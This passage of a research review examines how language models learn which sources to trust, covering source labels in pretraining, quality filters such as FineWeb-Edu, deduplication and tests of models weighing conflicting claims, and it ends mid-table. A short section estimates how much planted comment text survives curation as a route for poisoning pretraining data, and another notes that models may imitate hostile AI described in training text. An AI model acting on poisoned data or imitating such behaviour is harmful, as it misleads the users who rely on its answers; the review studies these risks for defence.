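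The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions from the two sources slightly differently and learn to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. In its simplest form, this would require the model's internal activity to encode, while it answers, which tag a definition had carried. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the tag from that activity, and it failed. A model that had learned to discount a campaign site in this way might therefore be unable to identify the site to a user as the reason for discounting a claim.

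### News sources and fact-checkers

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source attached, which agreed with TechNews in a chosen share of cases and with BusinessNews in the rest. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting reports.

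The model gave the TechNews description 98 percent of the time when TechNews was right about all 40 chatbots, 100 percent when it was right nine times in ten, and 92 percent when it was right three times in four. When the two sources were equally reliable, the figure was 60 percent, perhaps because a source called TechNews sounds like a better authority on chatbots. The 92 percent doesn't imply overconfidence, because someone who has to give one answer should always choose the source that is right three times in four, even while feeling only 75 percent sure. Berglund and colleagues recorded the model's answers but not its confidence, so their result shows that it ranked the sources correctly, not that it gave each the right weight. The result also covers only recall, since early runs in which the model had to behave as the more reliable source described were inconclusive.

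In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues at Google (2023) collected 20,871 statements that certified fact-checkers had reviewed, and asked three sizes of the company's PaLM 2 model whether each was true. They scored the answers on the 14,225 statements that had a clear verdict. Since 88 percent of these were false, a model could get 88 percent right by always answering no. They therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true statements a model accepts and the share of false ones it rejects, which gives a model that always answers no a score of 0.5. The smallest PaLM 2 scored 0.51, the next 0.72 and the largest 0.80.

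Those scores measure agreement with fact-checkers, but they can't show whether a model had learned to trust such publishers, had read the particular article, or could tell from the claim alone that it was implausible. The scoring also left out 6,646 statements with less clear-cut verdicts, including some that were partly true, misleading without being lies, or out of date. Much of the doubtful material in AI safety advocacy would fall into that group.

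Pythia, GPT-3 and PaLM 2 are now outdated. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes one explanation for both experiments with invented sources, which is that the model infers how reliable a source is by finding the hypothesis that best explains its training data. Nobody seems to have repeated the two-stage test on the kind of text that real models learn from, although Krasheninnikov and colleagues called this an important next step.

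### Agreement as a stand-in for truth

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the closest follow-up, suggests that such a model responds to a text's style and spelling. The researchers trained Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of invented people, in which a newspaper-style text gave one birth date and a novel-style text another. After training, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel's 64 percent of the time, and a higher probability than a social media post's 61 percent of the time. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text 60 percent of the time. In another family of models, larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

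This seems to conflict with the finding that apparent credibility mattered little in synthetic document fine-tuning, but the documents in that work all agreed, while these models had to choose between conflicting claims.

To find out where the preferences came from, Li and colleagues attached the names of invented newspapers to the biographies. They added unattributed texts that mostly supported one group of newspapers, then tested the model on people who appeared only in the newspapers and about whom the two groups disagreed. The model preferred the newspapers that had agreed with most texts about other people. When the added texts supported both groups equally, the preference disappeared. The design does not require the majority to be right, so the model could also come to prefer a newspaper that repeats a common mistake.

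Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, shows what happens with no source labels at all. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and measured

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

A model that merely reproduces its training text scores 50 percent. Models with between 418 million and 3 billion weights scored about 55 to 57 percent when the errors were random, but between 49 and 51 percent when one false rule produced all the errors. Smaller models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule. Models did favor the correct solutions over those from one false rule of a different design, so the consistency of the errors may not fully explain the results.

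These models are far smaller than commercial ones and were trained only on mathematics problems. Still, the result fits the expectation that scattered wrong dates for SB 53 do less harm than many campaigners repeating the same false claim about a state inspector. A label that distinguished those campaigners from more reliable sources could help.

### Web addresses and quality scores in pretraining

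Standard pretraining data usually includes the text of a page but not its address, author or date. Metadata conditioning restores some of this information by placing a label before each document. The label usually serves only as context, and the model isn't trained to predict it.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of training, then left it out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score on ten general tests of a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens.

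*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of label in a model of similar size. When trained with full web addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Coarse quality scores and broad topic labels did not reduce the tokens needed, and adding either to the address removed the benefit. The benefit appeared only when test questions came with five worked examples. The study also failed to reproduce the result of Gao and colleagues, possibly because it used different data, models and scoring.

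A follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that quality scores and topics do help if they are fine enough:

| Label before each document | Study | Training text saved |
|---|---|---|
| Website name | Gao and colleagues | 33% |
| Full web address | Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi | 40% |
| Coarse quality score, or broad topic and format | Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi | None |
| Quality score about ten times finer | Fan, Hashemi and colleagues | 40% |
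| Specific topic and format | Fan, Hashemi and colleagues | 20% |

Developers have begun to use the method outside small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes adding a line of text before each training document to give its type, language, domain and source. The developers say they did this to make learning more efficient.

A model can learn more efficiently from source labels without learning which sources are reliable. Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a meaningless string and got the same average score, so the benefit came from knowing which documents belonged together. This doesn't rule out that the model also learned which groups to trust, since the tags in the two-stage experiment were meaningless strings too. Gao and colleagues don't know whether the model gives priority to useful sources or just organises what it reads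 better, without learning which groups are good.

The tests can't settle the question either, because they mostly measure general knowledge and everyday reasoning. None compares a reliable site with an unreliable one on the same fact. The closest is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Adding website names raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but training a standard model on 50% more text raised it to 37.8. The quality scores in the Fan studies come from a classifier that rates how educational a page is, not whether it is true, so a clear, well-organised explanation of SB 53's imaginary inspector could score well.

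There is better evidence that models learn what kind of text to expect from a site. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before questions from a common-sense test. The model answered 60.9 percent correctly after a trivia site's address and 53.6 percent after the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Learning what people write on 4chan is different from learning to discount it, but it may be useful. If the address explains why a page contains a claim, training could in principle tie the claim to the site instead of storing it as a general fact.

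Models can also come to depend on labels. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on strings from 32 artificial grammars, with and without labels that identified the grammar. Given the first five symbols of an unlabelled string, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 percent of the time, and the model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, both did so about 82 percent of the time. The model trained with labels had apparently learned to rely on them and needed more text to complete a string without one. This may matter for chatbots, because people's questions are often short and rarely come with a web address.

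### What a label could teach about a campaign site

Suppose a campaign's site describes its own aims accurately but often gets statutes wrong. To learn this, a model needs other training documents whose content depends on whether each kind of statement is true. Interviews, news reports and accounts of the campaign's later actions could serve for the aims. A campaign decides its own aims, as a legislature decides its statutes, so most of this material will agree with the site. For the law, the model needs the statutes, along with compliance guides or legal questions with correct answers. These would serve the same purpose as the questions in the two-stage experiment.

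The next difficulty is keeping the two lessons apart. Here are invented figures for 100 statements on such a site:

| Subject | Statements | Right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign's aims | 80 | 76 (95%) | 19 |
| Statutes | 20 | 10 (50%) | 1 |
| Both together | 100 | 86 (86%) | 6.1 |

A reader who knows only the site's overall record would raise a belief from 50 to 86 percent after reading the site's next statement about a statute, when the belief should stay at 50. The reader would also be slightly too doubtful of what the site says about the campaign's aims. An industry group that is accurate about its members' products but careless about the bill it opposes would likewise get too much trust for its claims about the bill.

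A label for the whole site gives a model only the bottom row. The model also reads the page, though, so it could learn to combine the label with the page's subject and discount this site on statutes. Full addresses may make that easier, because the part after the website name usually indicates the topic, as "/about" and "/legislation/sb-53" would. In the follow-up study by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, the website name alone raised the average test score from 46.7 to 47.2, and the full address raised it to 47.7. But a full address is the same for every sentence on a page, so it can't distinguish the false claim about an inspector in the invented campaign paragraph from the sound argument two sentences later.

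No one has tested whether models can learn that a source is reliable on some subjects but not others, though a design by Li and colleagues could be adapted to do so. In some of their runs, both conflicting accounts came from the same invented newspaper, and only the volume number, below or above 1,000, showed which issues were reliable. Replacing volume numbers with subjects would test the case of the campaign site.

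The amount of evidence may be a greater obstacle. In the two-stage experiment, the model saw about 1,000 definitions with each of the two main tags, and each definition had five matching questions. The first stage repeated all of this 20 times. Berglund and colleagues needed only 40 chatbots, but they used a much larger model and a single kind of fact. A small campaign may have made only a few dozen checkable statements about statutes. A model would have to generalise from similar sites, so careless campaigns' errors would count against careful ones.

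For an obscure state bill, the evidence could even mislead a model. If nine campaign pages repeat the same wrong description and one page reproduces the statute, a model that judges sources by agreement will treat the statute as the outlier. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent. Similarly, Schuster and colleagues found that when models read conflicting texts, repeating the less credible source could reverse their preference for the more credible one.

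Developers could instead put reliability judgements directly into the training data. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) attributes models' neglect of source labels to training in which judging reliability "was never a prediction target". Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tried something close to this by placing the quality score after each document and training the model to predict it. The model learned to predict fine-grained scores very accurately, but only coarse scores improved its results on other tests. A score for legal accuracy could work the same way if someone first checked a large sample of pages against the statutes. The model would then learn to recognise pages that are likely to get a law wrong. The experiment would also have to test whether the model believes those pages less.

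The score would also need a date, because legislatures amend bills. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of pretraining on news, found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping web addresses and locations, and suggested publication dates as another label to try.

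## Filtering training data by source quality

Developers can keep a carelessly written page in the training data and label its source, but they more often take the blunter approach of leaving out pages they judge to be poor. Whether that protects a model from errors like SB 53's imaginary inspector depends on what they measure when they judge quality.

### From crawl to corpus

Most open training sets begin with Common Crawl, a free archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they turned 96 of those snapshots into FineWeb, a corpus of English text, and then into a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu.

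| Step | What it removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction and basic filters | Menus, adult sites, pages in other languages, repetitive text | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication | Near-copies within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | Placeholder text, pages with few full sentences or many repeated lines | 15 trillion |
| Educational filter (FineWeb-Edu only) | Pages that score below 3 out of 5 | 1.3 trillion |

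No step checks whether a page is accurate, and hardly any uses information about who published it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, describes a pipeline that starts with 252.6 billion crawled documents and keeps 38.7 billion after the early filters. Length rules removed 103.4 billion documents, while web address rules, which look for banned words, removed 2.3 billion, less than 1 percent of the starting total. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) lists only two such site-level signals in production pipelines, domain blocklists and starting points taken from links on social media.

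Developers also have a reason not to filter too hard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes every filtering decision as a trade-off between the quality of the corpus and its size. The report covers a model that the company Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens.

Deduplication matters for advocacy because campaigns reprint each other's text. FineWeb's method breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. If all 8 fingerprints in any group match, it treats the two pages as copies. For pages whose sequences overlap by a proportion s, the chance of a match is

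1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 98.8 percent at s = 0.85, 77 percent at 0.75 and only 5 percent at 0.5. The method will therefore nearly always catch a press release that a website reprinted with a new first line, but it will usually miss one that a campaigner half rewrote.

FineWeb keeps one page at random from each cluster of copies. Suppose a campaign changes "March" to "September" on its SB 53 page after another site has reprinted the old version. The two pages are almost identical, so FineWeb treats them as copies and keeps one of the two dates at random.

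Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that stayed online for years could enter the corpus many times. They had first removed copies across all the snapshots, but the resulting model was little better than one trained without deduplication. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text left after this wider removal was worse training data than the text it had removed. *Olmo 3* treats a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality. That may hold for web pages in general, but ten reprints of a press release about SB 53 are only one piece of evidence about the law.

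### Educational value from 0 to 5

To build the filter for FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to score 460,000 web pages for educational value. Running Llama on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to predict its scores and kept the pages that the smaller model scored 3 or higher. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

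A page's score is the sum of up to five points. The first is for containing some basic information relevant to education, and the second is for covering such material more directly, even if the page is disorganised. The third is for being coherent and introducing ideas from a school curriculum. The fourth is for clear and consistent writing like that of a textbook chapter, and the fifth is for outstanding teaching material that contains nothing too complex for a child. The instructions include no criterion for factual accuracy.

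If the campaign group expanded its paragraph into a page called "How California regulates AI", explaining in short, clear paragraphs what a bill is, how one becomes law and why a government might want inspectors, Llama could reasonably give it 3 or 4 points. Writing March instead of September would break none of the scoring rules. The text of SB 53 would probably score lower, because a statute is hard for a schoolchild to read. Penedo and colleagues found that pages on business, finance and law made up a smaller share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while pages on history, culture and politics made up a larger share. The filter may therefore score a readable description of a law higher than the law itself. Many campaign pages would fail too, because appeals for money and signatures teach nothing.

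In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much presentation matters by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. The model was told to keep the information and change only the format. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 percent of the pages (7 percent according to the abstract) went from a score of 2 or less to the threshold of 3. Part of the problem is the Llama scores that the small model was trained on. On 100 pages chosen from those whose scores had changed most, human raters gave 0.77 points less on average than Llama did. The small model can also read only 512 tokens, about 400 words, so an error further down a page may lie outside the part it scores.

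Other classifiers learn from examples instead of a points scale. The developer supplies a set of good documents, and the classifier learns to tell them from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this kind gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)]

where p_good(x) is the probability of such a page in the good set and p_web(x) its probability on the ordinary web. Changing the month in which SB 53 became law barely affects either number, so it barely affects the score. Their experiments suggest that these scores mostly track style and subject, and that the filters help by removing noise.

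The filters do improve test scores. Among models with 1.7 billion weights trained on equal amounts of text, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a recent model whose developers still used FineWeb-Edu, at the threshold that removes about 92 percent of the original data. But a higher score on school science gives little information about how a model will answer questions about a state bill.

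### How reliable the sites are

Site ratings measure source quality more directly. Organisations such as Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard rate publishers on their factual reporting, and *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses a collection that combines six databases into one score for each of 11,520 news domains. *CrediBench* (2025) has labels for 662,000 domains and connects them to Common Crawl. But its categories include malware and phishing as well as misinformation, and a site with none of these can still describe a law incorrectly.

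No published study seems to have used such ratings to compare a corpus before and after a quality filter, so nobody knows whether FineWeb-Edu's filter makes the average source more reliable. Missing ratings would be an obstacle to such a study. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares Wikipedia with Elon Musk's encyclopedia Grokipedia, found that most citations in each are unrated. Small campaign sites are probably less likely to be rated than the sources an encyclopedia cites.

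The evidence is better on which sites let crawlers in. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. These files tell crawlers what they may collect. Among sites that had one, 60.0 percent of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023.

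Between 40 and 50 percent of the reputable sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the misinformation sites. If the rates were 45 and 5 percent, misinformation sites would make up roughly 21 percent of the sampled sites still open to Common Crawl, up from 13 percent of the full sample, before any filtering. The sample doesn't represent the web, and developers can also license news articles directly. Still, campaigns want readers and so have little reason to block crawlers, and many of the newspapers that might correct their claims already block them.

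A site's rating also doesn't cover what visitors add to its pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of that text survives curation by simulating comments on real pages from Common Crawl. They detected comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of the pages carrying those then survived the filters:

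0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent of crawled pages (the introduction has 0.15 percent). That is a small share of a very large number. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The quality classifier on its own passed 47.1 percent of the pages that reached it.

### Filters that try to measure accuracy

A few pipelines consider whether text is true. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared their pipeline with four others and judged that FineWeb and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC assess factual accuracy only in part, and that DCLM and C4 don't assess it at all. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) states that its pipeline doesn't verify facts and may retain misinformation. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a classifier whose criteria include factual reliability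 and the use of credible sources.

CORTEX and Gaperon both use language models to score their examples, and these models can reliably mark down a wrong date only if they have learned the right one. However, two features of CORTEX would suit legal text. It extracts publication dates and separates time-sensitive documents from timeless ones before scoring them. It also scores individual sentences and removes the poor ones, so a filter built this way could in principle drop the sentence about the inspector and keep the argument for outside reviewers.

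In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one billion weights to score articles' reliability from 0.1 to 1. They meant it for people browsing the web, but a developer could use it as a filter. Each training article's initial score was a weighted average of three organisations' ratings of its site. The researchers then damaged some articles and reduced their scores to match. Altering the numbers in an article halved its score, and replacing words with their opposites multiplied it by 0.4. On new material, the model's scores were typically off by about 0.1.

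These alterations are cruder than real mistakes. The program deleted numbers, or multiplied or divided them by about 1.5 to 3, so it might turn 2025 into 4050. A model can learn to spot that without knowing any law, whereas a mistaken date like "March 2025" looks normal.

Even a filter that recognised every falsehood might not produce the most accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports experiments on three models with about 7 billion weights, which wrote biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. The researchers fine-tuned each model either on reference text from Wikipedia or on its own writing, after removing claims that a probe of its internal activity classified as false. The models' own writing was less accurate than the reference text, but training on it gave more accurate models:

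| Training text for Mistral 7B | Correct claims in new biographies |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% |
| Reference text | 54.9% |
| Reference text, keeping only claims the probe accepted | 66.9% |
| Its own writing, keeping only claims the probe accepted | 76.6% |

The share of correct claims in Llama 2's plot summaries fell from 47.4 to 25.8 percent after the model was trained on reference text. A likely explanation is that training on unfamiliar facts, even accurate ones, teaches a model to assert facts it hasn't learned. That would also explain why, in the third row, removing claims from text the researchers assumed to be correct still improved the model.

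The result concerns fine-tuning, and the test questions were about people who weren't in the training text. It is no evidence that a model pretrained on false accounts of SB 53 would describe the law correctly. But it means that a developer should judge an accuracy filter by testing the model as well as checking the text that passes.

### What a filter costs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 advocacy pages about AI laws, 200 of which contain a false legal claim. A filter drops 70 percent of those 200 pages and 20 percent of the other 800.

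| | With a false claim | Sound | Total | Share with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Dropped | 140 | 160 | 300 | 47% |
| Kept | 60 | 640 | 700 | 8.6% |

The filter cuts the error share by more than half, but over half of the pages it drops are sound. As in updating a belief, the starting odds of a false claim, 200 to 800, are multiplied by a ratio, here the survival rates of false and sound pages, 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375.

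If a filter keeps both kinds of page at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and the share of pages with a false claim doesn't change. A filter that kept 8 percent of each kind, about the proportion that FineWeb-Edu keeps overall, would leave 16 pages with a false claim and 64 without, so 20 percent of the remaining pages would still have one. A filter that responds only to style may keep both kinds at nearly the same rate.

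When errors are rare, filtering also removes more sound pages for each bad one. If only 20 of the 1,000 pages had a false claim, the original filter would drop 14 of them along with 196 sound pages, or 14 sound pages for each bad one. The share of pages with a false claim would fall from 2 percent to 0.8 percent.

The best argument for filtering is that it acts before a model learns anything false. Tian and Rizoiu found that later training on the truth doesn't always undo the damage. Losing 160 sound pages matters most when the subject is an obscure state bill, because those might be most of the accurate pages about it.

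The 140 pages that rightly failed may also contain good arguments, as the campaign paragraph does. It is harder to establish whether whole viewpoints disappear with them. Ceron and colleagues' figures for Olmo 3 are mildly reassuring. Its main corpus has 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the more heavily filtered corpus for a later stage of training has 1.66. Documents with either leaning make up 6.0 percent of the first and 4.9 percent of the second. But the two corpora also differ in their sources, and the left-right balance doesn't show whether supporters or opponents of AI regulation lost more pages.

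The harm to some groups of writers is clearer. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised it from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit posts, and from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar pages tend to favor text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Such a filter could therefore remove a volunteer's accurate page about SB 53 and keep a lobbying firm's polished but mistaken one.

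Credibility ratings can be biased against advocacy. In an example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3 gave the Bluegrass Institute a low rating because it appeared to be a think tank with "a clear ideological bias", although Media Bias/Fact Check rates its credibility as high. A filter that rated sources this way would drop advocacy for having a point of view. Similarly, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took their reputable sites only from categories at or near the political centre and from pro-science sites. That selection makes sense for comparing newspapers, but it would exclude many accurate campaigners.

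A model trained on heavily filtered data may also be worse at recognising false claims. If a user pastes in the campaign page, a model that has read about the inspector and the rebuttals can identify the error from memory, while one that has read only the statute has to work it out. The perplexity figures make this plausible, since they show a model becoming less familiar with the kinds of text the filter removed. Nobody seems to have tested whether filtering has this effect on false claims about laws.

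In 2025, Google DeepMind discussed a broader filter that would remove pessimistic text about AI, and considered its drawbacks. The concern is that models may imitate the hostile machines they read about, and the filter in *Alignment Pretraining* did reduce harmful choices. But a filter that selects text by outlook rather than accuracy would remove a correct warning about a model's test results and keep an industry group's false account of SB 53. It could also leave a model poorly informed about risks that users ask it to explain.

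### Alternatives to removal

A developer can also label a flagged page by source, as Fan and colleagues did. The other main options are to give the page less weight, correct it, or place it next to the primary source. The table applies these to the 300 flagged pages in the example. It assumes that anyone who checks a flagged page against the statute finds every false legal claim in it.

| Treatment of the flagged pages | False-claim pages as a share of the training mix | Effect on the 160 sound pages |
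|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 8.6% | Lost |
| Count each as a quarter of a page | 12.3% | Less influence |
| Correct the false claims | 6.0% | None |
| Add the relevant part of the statute to each | 20%, with the statute next to 140 of the 200 | None |

Down-weighting can be done with existing methods. Gaperon used quality scores to decide both whether to include a document and how often the model trained on it, and Olmo 3 repeats higher-quality pages. Either method suits a filter that makes many mistakes, because a wrongly flagged page keeps some influence, but both leave more false text in the training data than removal does.

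Correction gives the lowest share in the table, and there is some evidence that it works. In the bushfire experiment, models trained on corrected posts made the false claim far less often than models trained on the originals. But someone has to check 300 pages against the law to fix 140. A language model could do much of this with the statute in its context, though it could introduce new errors. Rewriting also makes the corpus misrepresent what the campaign published, so a model trained on it couldn't correctly answer a question about what campaigners got wrong about SB 53.

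Pairing avoids that problem. The model is trained on the claim that a state inspector must approve every new model, and then on the sections of the law that require only publication and reporting. If it learns from the contrast, it gains the fact, some practice at recognising the error, and evidence about which kind of source to trust. If it doesn't, as can happen even when a document marks a claim as false, it has been trained on the error again. An experiment comparing paired pages with corrected ones would take little compute on a small model, and should come before anyone uses pairing on a large scale.

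Outdated pages, by contrast, need only a label with their date. A news story from August 2024 that describes California as still deciding on its first such law was correct when it was published. Removing it would lose part of the record, and updating it would make it wrong about 2024.

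## Tests of models reading sources that disagree

A filter changes only what a model learns in training. A chatbot that searches the web can still find the campaign page about SB 53, perhaps along with the statute, and its answer then depends on which text it follows. To find out why a model follows one source over another, researchers give models claims from different sources and measure how much each claim changes the answer.

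### Learn2Discern

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, built a test called Learn2Discern. Each trial has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question with a numerical answer T, such as the share of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. Record its first answer, P₁.
2. Multiply T by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3 to produce a claim, C.
3. Tell the model that a real news site gave C as the answer, and ask what it thinks now.
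4. Record the second answer, P₂, and the size of the change, Δ = |P₁ − P₂|.

The 4,248 questions came from trivia collections, an opinion survey, World Bank statistics and real web searches. The 132 news sites ranged from obscure to popular, and half of them fell below a cut-off for reliability. Each site's reliability score, R, combined several published ratings. The two main measures are

source discernment = ρ(Δ, R)

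truth discernment = ρ(Δ, I), where I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

ρ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if larger changes always go with higher values of R or I, and 0 if there is no relationship. I is how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer was. If the right answer is 60 and the model's first answer is 50, a claim of 60 has an I of 10, and a claim of 120 has an I of 10 − 60 = −50. A discerning model would change its answer more in response to the claim of 60.

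Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. These four show the range of results:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer when shown a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. When two sites of different reliability made the same claim about the same question, the models shifted more for the more reliable site only 51 or 52 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The size of the shift correlated more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), but both correlations were weak.

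The scores may understate how well the models judge sources. In 48 percent of trials the model kept its first answer, and a model that already knows the answer is right to ignore a false claim from any site. Such trials pull the correlation towards zero, so even an ideal model would score well below 1. A model could also reasonably doubt that a reputable newspaper had published triple the World Bank's figure, and in fact no such newspaper had. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether this doubt mattered by telling two of the smaller models that they had searched the web and confirmed what the site said. Source discernment stayed close to zero. Neither explanation accounts for popularity having more influence than reliability.

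A model might ignore reliability because it misjudges the sites, or because it judges them well and doesn't use the judgement. To separate these causes, the researchers asked the models to rate each site from 0 to 1 before answering again. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so they had a fair but imperfect idea of which sites were reliable. How much they changed their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. Both faults therefore contribute. The second is probably worse in ordinary use, because this prompt also told the models to change their answers more for reliable sites, which a user asking about SB 53 doesn't do.

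Asking for a rating first improved source discernment, but only to 0.089. Asking the models whether their first answers had been right made them better at keeping correct answers, and asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two of the measures related to truth. Telling the models to treat the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but they then changed their answers too readily and gave up correct ones.

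Larger and newer models generally had better truth discernment but not better source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can detect an implausible number through general reasoning but has to know particular sites to judge their reliability. Models also used outside claims best on the kinds of questions they already answered well. If that holds for law, a search will help least with subjects the model knows poorly, such as an obscure state bill.

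### Official names and repeated claims

In Learn2Discern the model's stored knowledge competes with a single claim. Schuster and colleagues removed stored knowledge from the contest by inventing people, buildings, organisations and other subjects. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as where an organisation has its headquarters, and asked which value was right. Then they attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, and measured

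source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the first table's value. They presented every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Across all the models, government ranked first, newspapers second and individuals last. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which fits the effect of popularity in Learn2Discern.

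Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set one government table against a claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table, naming both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 points |

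In the first and third cases, every model switched to the claim from social media. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, yet it had nearly the full effect. Naming two users above one table gives as much evidence as giving each user a table, but it had less than a fifth of the effect. The models responded mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of users making the claim.

An instruction to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and kept one copy unchanged as a teacher while they trained another as a student. For each conflict they wrote a prompt U without repetition and a prompt R that repeated one of the tables, and trained the student to minimise

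loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R)

where D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's preferences close to the teacher's. The second pushes the student to answer a prompt with repetition as the teacher answers one without it.

The researchers trained on claims from newspapers and private individuals, then tested on claims from government agencies and social media users. When a government source conflicted with an unattributed claim, the training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.55. It kept 72.5 percent of the original preference for the government source. When the conflicting claim came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3 percent.

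That is a large improvement, but the test covered only one small model answering multiple-choice questions about tidy tables. The training also preserves the teacher's preferences, sensible or not. A search engine could instead remove copies before the model reads them, though Schuster and colleagues point out that this is harder with real pages than with identical tables.

The researchers also let the models choose "Can't be answered", a sensible reply when two equally plausible accounts conflict. Nine of the 13 models gave this answer an average probability of about 12 percent or less, even when the tables had sources.

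### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

One web page may add information that another lacks rather than contradict it, and a model asked for a summary has to decide whether to include that information. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined this case and two simpler ones in *The SMeL Test*. They had a model write documents about fictitious government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as an encyclopedia, a newspaper, a web forum and fan fiction, and gave each document a suitable web address. They told the tested models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of failure rates across sources or pairs of sources.

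| Task | What counts as failure | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
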